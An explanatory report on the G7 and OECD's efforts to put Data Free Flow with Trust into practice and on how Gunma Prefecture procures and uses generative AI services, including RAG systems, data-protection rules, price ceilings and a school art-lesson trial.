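Japan wanted a stronger structure on the government side. At the OECD meeting in May 2024, Kono discussed a possible new committee on data governance with Türkiye, the European Commission and business representatives. Ministers at the meeting welcomed the Expert Community but agreed only to start discussions on "possible options" for the committees. A year later, Kono's successor was still calling for a stronger committee structure, according to the Digital Agency's *Digital Minister Taira attended the OECD Ministerial Council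 Meeting 2025* (2025). In the March 2026 slides, the Digital Policy Committee is still in charge.

The name IAP is also used less now. The OECD's *Data free flow with trust*, its short introduction to the subject, refers only to the Expert Community.

### What the expert groups have done

In December 2023, the G7 proposed four initial projects. They have advanced at different speeds, and other bodies working on the same problems have done some of the follow-up.

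- **Making transfer rules easier to find.** The G7 suggested an international repository of national rules. Kono proposed building one with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and expected the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia, a guest at Takasaki, to lead the project. In 2025, under a separate programme between Japan and ASEAN, officials had a prototype that collects the laws and guidelines of ASEAN countries, and interviewed companies. The OECD working group is mapping regional efforts of this kind and comparing national laws.
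- **Cross-border payments.** A bank may have to pass on a customer's details to prevent money laundering while privacy rules limit what it can send. A working group is studying such conflicts. In May 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators, also opened a forum on payments data with the OECD and the Financial Action Task Force, the global body against money laundering, according to the FSB's *Forum on Cross-Border Payments Data convenes for the first time* (2025).
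- **Privacy-enhancing technologies.** These let people use data without seeing all of it. Homomorphic encryption, for example, makes it possible to calculate with data that stays encrypted. Japan, Canada and the OECD held a third expert workshop on the subject in 2025. That June, the OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* (2025) described how developers can use such methods to train AI models on confidential data or to build models together.
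- **Safeguards on government access.** The G7 wanted more countries to align with the OECD declaration. In December 2025, the members' privacy regulators were still promising to consider how best to help promote its principles.

The OECD has since added a group on health data, and Japan expects another on the reliability of data in supply chains. Most of this work consists of studies, workshops and collections of examples. The prototype comes closest to something a company could use, but it covers only one region.

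### Were there still "few concrete results"?

Before the Takasaki meeting, Tech7 complained that DFFT was widely understood but that there were "still few concrete results". That was a fair description of its first four years, which had produced a G20 statement, a roadmap and an action plan. Tech7 asked the G7 to create an international framework for putting DFFT into practice, and offered expertise and examples. Three months after the meeting, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, still thought the G7 needed to turn DFFT from a "talking point" into an action plan. ITIF's *How G7 Can Use Data Free Flow With Trust to Build Global* (2023) placed its hopes in practical agreements among small groups of countries, especially through the new secretariat at the OECD.

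Tech7 got its framework within eight months, but it is much harder to find a data transfer that has become easier or cheaper as a result. The OECD's *Moving forward on data free flow with trust*, a study that the ministers welcomed in Takasaki, reported that companies wanted transparent, predictable rules that fit how businesses work. The repository could help with transparency, but companies would still have to comply with each country's laws.

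The rules themselves have not moved much closer together either. In a policy brief for the G7, Tan (2025) described approaches to data governance as still fragmented and recommended building on regional agreements. In March 2026, the Digital Agency told its advisers that restrictions on moving data across borders were increasing worldwide. The members' privacy regulators wrote in their *Data Free Flow with Trust position paper* (G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities, 2025) that "further work is needed to achieve DFFT". They had compared two certification schemes that companies can use for transfers, one under the GDPR and one under the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules, but a certificate under one does not yet count under the other.

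Kono would probably answer that this is too much to ask. The former minister wrote that it "seems impossible to converge the data related regulations globally", at least in the short term. The IAP was meant to help countries cooperate despite their differences, and Kono expected it to produce guidelines, principles, reports and technical cooperation. By that standard it has made a start, and governments continue to support it. G7 leaders reaffirmed the importance of putting DFFT into practice at their 2025 summit in Canada.

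But the companies were complaining about results, and they are still largely right about those. At the OECD's ministerial meeting in June 2026, seven years after Osaka, Japan's vice-minister still spoke of "advancing DFFT from concept to implementation", according to the Digital Agency's *Vice-Minister Misumi attended the OECD Ministerial Meeting 2026* (2026).

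## How does Gunma's prefectural government use generative AI?

Gunma's prefectural government uses generative AI mainly for office work. By March 2025 it had a system that answers officials' questions using laws, guidelines and manuals. It then planned a trial for municipalities, organised a joint purchase for them and invited bids for a new service for its own staff. It also sought a supplier for a trial of generative AI in school art lessons. The prefecture set detailed rules for protecting data in these services, but there are few published figures on how often people use them or how much time they save.

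### The DX programmes

The AI services are part of a wider programme of digital transformation (DX), the Japanese government's usual term for redesigning services and work around digital technology. In fiscal 2020, under Governor Yamamoto, the prefecture created a DX division and a division for reforming work processes, according to *新・ぐんまDX加速化プログラム*, its DX plan for 2024 to 2026. The national government opened its Digital Agency later, in September 2021. In fiscal 2021 Gunma added a DX headquarters chaired by the governor and a DX team in every department, and began to recruit ICT specialists. A year later it moved its office computers to the internet from LGWAN, the closed network that connects Japan's local governments, which later affected which AI services it could buy.

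The first DX programme ran from 2021 to 2023. By the prefecture's count, 103 of its 112 projects (92%) met their targets. They included a vaccination record, a health app and evacuation drills on the messaging service LINE. The prefecture attributed the missed targets to changes in the projects. Its timeline describes 2023 as the year when results appeared, listing the G7 meeting, a national conference on digital policy and a prize for its DX work.

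Residents noticed less of a change. The prefecture asks them each year whether they feel that various policies are working, and gives each answer a score:

- "I feel this": 100
- "I somewhat feel this": 75
- "Neither": 50
- "I don't feel this much": 25
- "I don't feel this": 0

It then averages the scores. In 2022 the average was 44.6 on whether online procedures had made dealing with government more convenient, and 52.1 on the use of digital technology to improve education. The average would be 50 if every resident had answered "neither", or if half had chosen the top answer and half the bottom one. So residents were, on average, slightly negative about online procedures and almost neutral about education. The prefecture summarised residents' sense of digitalisation as "around half", which is easy to misread as meaning half of the residents. Both scores had risen since 2020, from 42.3 for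 online procedures and 45.8 for education, but most of the gain in education came in the first year.

The second programme covers 2024 to 2026. It aims to train people for digital and creative work and find them jobs, offer first-class public services, and run pioneering projects in fields from farming to disaster response. Generative AI comes under public services, where the prefecture wanted to set an example with new technology. It also wanted to help small municipalities, whose few employees kept putting off digital transformation because they were so busy with existing work.

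### Why the prefecture pays for AI

In the 2024 plan, the prefecture gave two reasons for buying a service instead of using free chatbots: their providers may train models on what people type, and employees could not enter confidential material. As a result, employees were not making full use of the technology.

If an official pastes an unpublished budget proposal into a free chatbot to get a summary, the company may keep the text and train a later model on it, and the official has no contract forbidding this. A paid service can come with a contract that prohibits such use. Even then, not every kind of data is acceptable, and the prefecture still excluded residents' data from the material it planned to load into its 2026 service.

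The prefecture planned to choose a supplier, set up the service, use it and study what other AI products could do. In 2026 it would switch to a better product, because the technology was changing so fast. It hoped to free employees for work that only they can do. The schedule contains no target for the number of users or hours saved, so nobody can use it to judge whether the project succeeded.

The first stage went ahead, and in its report on fiscal 2024 Gunma Prefecture reported that it had set up an AI system for work that needs specialist knowledge, one that draws on the prefecture's own collection of laws, guidelines, manuals and handbooks.

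### From a municipal trial to regular use

In June 2025, Gunma Prefecture invited bids for a generative AI trial in three to five municipal bodies, which could be cities, towns, villages or the associations through which municipalities run services together. The trial was meant to establish what the bodies could use generative AI for and what functions they would need in a permanent service. The prefecture would sign the contract and pay, and the supplier would hold at least one two-hour training session for all the bodies.

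The joint purchase followed in January 2026. Under the bidding rules (Gunma Prefecture's *生成 AI サービス導入・提供業務に係る公募型プロポーザル公募要領*), a council run from the prefecture's DX division would select one preferred supplier. Each municipal body would then negotiate and sign its own contract, from April 2026 at the earliest and only if it had the budget. This spares a small town the work of writing a specification and comparing bids, while leaving it free to choose its own options or decline to sign.

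In April 2026 the prefecture invited bids for a generative AI service for its own offices. When one bidder called the ten months of use a trial period, the prefecture replied that it was buying a service for regular work (Gunma Prefecture's answers to bidders, *群馬県生成AI利用環境整備業務に係る公募型プロポーザル 質問及び回答*, 2026). The table compares the minimum terms of the three procurements.

| | Municipal trial, 2025 | Joint municipal purchase, 2026 | Prefecture's own service, 2026 |
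|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The prefecture | Each municipal body | The prefecture |
| Users | 20 at once in each body | 30 at once in each body | 100 in total |
| Period of use | Five months | Varies by body; extendable to March 2031 | Ten months |
| AI model | Equal to GPT-4o | Equal to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Equal to GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.0 |
| Network | LGWAN | LGWAN and the internet | The internet |

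The last row reflects the prefecture's move to the internet in 2022. One company asked whether it could offer the prefecture a product that runs on LGWAN, as the municipalities' services must. The prefecture answered that access from the internet was mandatory, but that it would not automatically reject a bid for failing to meet a mandatory requirement.

The specification for the joint purchase repeats much of the one for the trial, but Gunma Prefecture added requirements for image recognition, speech recognition, and at least one model that people can use without a limit on the amount of text. The prefecture may have added these because of what it learned from the trial, but AI products had also improved in the meantime.

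### How the system finds its answers

All three services use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a chosen set of documents for relevant passages and a language model uses them to answer. Without RAG, a model answers from its training data, which probably doesn't include a prefecture's internal manuals.

Suppose an official has worked late during a flood warning and wants to know whether the prefecture will pay for a taxi home. A typical RAG system would work like this:

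1. Beforehand, a colleague loads the travel expense rules and the disaster duty manual. The software cuts them into short passages and stores each one with a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The official types the question in ordinary language. The software turns it into numbers in the same way and looks for the passages with the closest match.
3. The software sends the question and the best passages to the language model, with an instruction to answer from them.
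4. The model writes an answer, and the screen shows which files the passages came from.
5. The official opens the file and checks the rule before claiming the fare.

The last step matters because the answer can still be wrong. The search may find the general rule on taxis and miss an exception for disaster duty in another chapter. Someone may have loaded last year's rules. The model may misread a passage that the search found correctly. Gunma Prefecture's specification for its own service, *群馬県生成AI利用環境整備業務 仕様書*, requires the system to name the files used for an answer. A supplier earns extra points if its system can also show the exact passage, which would save the official from searching through a long manual.

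The prefecture wants every user to be able to add, change and delete documents, and to limit who can see them. This would let the people who know the rules keep them up to date without waiting for the DX division. It would also make two versions of the same manual more likely to end up in the system.

RAG does not change the model, although the prefecture sometimes writes in its documents that the AI "learns" its data. The system gives the model the relevant passages with each question, so the prefecture can load its manuals and still forbid the supplier to train a model on them.

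Bidders for the joint purchase had to show what difference RAG made by loading a long-term plan of the city of Tomioka, asking the system three set questions with and without RAG, and submitting both sets of answers. This is a sensible way to compare products, but the test was easy because the companies knew the questions in advance, ran the test themselves and could choose whichever of their models answered best. It also used only a single plan, which is easier to search than a collection of hundreds of overlapping manuals would be.

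### Rules for data

The prefecture's own service may use prefectural documents but not information about residents. An official could therefore ask how to process a benefit claim, but the system would hold no claimants' files. The exclusion covers the documents that staff load, but the specification does not require software to detect personal data in their questions. The prefecture therefore has to rely on employees to leave out names and addresses.

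Gunma Prefecture did require such detection for the municipal trial, and it kept the requirement in the joint purchase. The prefecture gives extra points to products that let a municipality set its own list of forbidden words. Such a list can catch a word like "diagnosis" but may miss a description that identifies someone without using any listed word.

In all three procurements, the prefecture bars suppliers from training AI models on what users type or on the answers they receive. For its own service, the ban also covers the documents loaded into it, which the supplier must keep separate from other customers' data. Supplier employees may look at the prefecture's material only when they have to, for example to investigate a fault the prefecture has reported. The prefecture can inspect how a supplier handles personal information, and can cancel the contract and claim damages if the supplier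 breaks the rules.

Users of the prefecture's service log in with an e-mail address or similar ID and a password. A second check, such as a code or a restriction to certain internet addresses, is optional and earns the bidder extra points. This minimum is fairly low for a system full of internal documents, since a stolen password could be enough to get in.

The municipal services and the prefecture's own service differ most in their rules on logs. In the municipal services, administrators must be able to read and export everything that users type and receive. According to Gunma Prefecture's *群馬県域における生成AIサービス共同利用実証事業に係る公募型プロポーザル 質問回答* (2025), the prefecture planned to have administrator rights alongside each municipal body during the trial. Its officials could therefore, in principle, have read municipal employees' conversations with the AI. For its own staff, the prefecture requires a record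 only of who used the service and when. This protects employees' privacy and avoids creating a second store of sensitive text, but officials cannot use the record to check whether someone has pasted in a resident's medical history.

The G7 ministers had wanted organisations to adopt international AI standards. For the joint purchase, the prefecture asked suppliers for certification under ISO/IEC information security standards or an equivalent. It did not ask for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the newer standard on managing AI.

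### Ceilings and prices

The prefecture set a ceiling of 4.4 million yen, including tax, for the municipal trial and told companies to assume five participating bodies. That comes to 880,000 yen for each body, or 176,000 yen a month over the minimum of five months. If each body has 20 users, the monthly ceiling is 8,800 yen per user.

The prefecture's price ceiling for its own service is 4,985,800 yen including tax, or 498,580 yen a month for ten months. That is almost 5,000 yen per user per month with 100 users, and about 2,000 yen with 250, the number for which the prefecture gives extra points. The trial looks more expensive, but its ceiling also had to cover training, and the supplier had to set up a separate system for each body.

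Gunma Prefecture's *群馬県生成AI利用環境整備業務 企画提案要領* (2026), the bidding rules for the prefecture's own service, states that the price ceiling indicates the scale of the project and not the planned contract price. The preferred bidder had to submit a new estimate after agreeing on the details. But the final price may not be much lower than the ceiling, because price is not among the selection criteria for either this service or the trial. A company was disqualified if it went over the ceiling but gained no points for staying well below it.

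The minimum allowance is also modest. Each person in the prefecture's service must be able to use at least 100,000 tokens a month, counting both questions and answers. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model processes. RAG uses them up quickly because it adds passages to every question. If each exchange takes 5,000 tokens, the minimum allows 20 questions a month, or about one every working day.

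### Art lessons and English essays

In August 2024, Gunma Prefecture invited bids of up to 19 million yen to run a trial of generative AI in art lessons at primary and lower secondary schools. That limit was about twice the combined ceilings for the municipal trial and the prefecture's own service. A national grant for digital projects supported the trial. The prefecture chose art because it wants to train young people for digital and creative work, and it hoped to find out how AI could help children develop their creativity.

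Gunma Prefecture's draft specification describes an AI that praises children, asks questions, repeats back what they have said, helps them organise their ideas and encourages the next step. If a child had painted a green sky, for example, the AI might ask what the weather was like in that world. The child would still decide what to paint, and the AI would not make the picture.

The prefecture planned for 30 teachers to each use the system in one lesson a day from October 2024 to March 2025. It estimated 600 lessons a month, in which 30 people would each have 20 exchanges with the AI, for a total of 360,000 exchanges a month. At the ceiling, the trial would cost about 9 yen per exchange, including technical support in schools.

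Children needed stricter safeguards than officials. The AI's answers had to exclude illegal and harmful content, and administrators would monitor who used the AI, what they typed and what it replied. Users could ask to have all their logs deleted. The supplier could not use what children typed to train AI for other purposes, and had to take account of age limits on AI services. The prefecture also planned to involve specialists in art education and in the ethical and legal problems of AI.

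It is less clear how the trial could show that AI helps creativity. The supplier had to report the number of uses, the accuracy of the answers and users' reactions, but children may enjoy talking to an AI that praises them without becoming more inventive. To find out whether AI makes them more inventive, teachers would have to compare the children's work with that of similar classes without AI, which the draft specification did not require.

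The prefecture also trained teachers. According to Gunma Prefecture's *生成 AIの活用にかかる教職員研修の実施について*, 73 people took an online course on the basics of generative AI and the education ministry's guidelines in July 2024. At classes in August, participants tried image, video and sound tools and discussed how to use AI in lessons and for office tasks such as summarising documents. The prefecture gives the August attendance as 71, but its figures by school type add up to 81.

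Teachers at Gunma Prefectural Chuo Secondary School in Takasaki could not correct English paragraphs often enough for pupils to revise and try again. The school's *大規模言語モデルのAPIを活用した中等生向け個別最適化英語ライティング指導の革新* describes Arizona AI, a platform that the project's researcher built with OpenAI's models to address this problem. Pupils get immediate comments on their writing, then correct it themselves in red pen and write out a clean copy.

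### Use and time saved

In its report on fiscal 2024, the prefecture devotes one sentence to generative AI in its offices. It says the system gives accurate answers and makes work more efficient, but doesn't give the number of users, error rate, cost or hours saved. The same report does include usage figures for other services, such as 172,448 uses of the online application system.

The prefecture should be able to do better with the 2026 service. One bidder asked it to drop the requirement for logs because they could be expensive. The prefecture refused, saying it needed the logs to collect results and see how often each person used the service. Publishing those usage numbers would show whether employees kept using the service after the first few weeks.

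Time saved is harder to measure. In the joint purchase, a report on hours saved is only a desirable feature, not a requirement. Software can record when an official asked for a summary, but not how long the official would have taken to write it or how long it took to check. A better test would time similar tasks with and without AI, including the checking.

The calls for bids predate the contracts, so they do not include the suppliers' names or the final prices. The prefecture planned to announce the preferred suppliers for the trial in July 2025, for the joint purchase in February 2026 and for its own service in May 2026.

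The prefecture's own service is also small. Gunma did not restrict it to particular departments and set no upper limit on users, but required capacity for only 100. The prefecture's network has about 6,900 terminals at some 230 sites, so 100 users would be one for every 69 terminals, and 250 users one for every 28. By comparison, Yamagata Prefecture, in northern Japan, sought a generative AI service with RAG for all its offices from April 2026.
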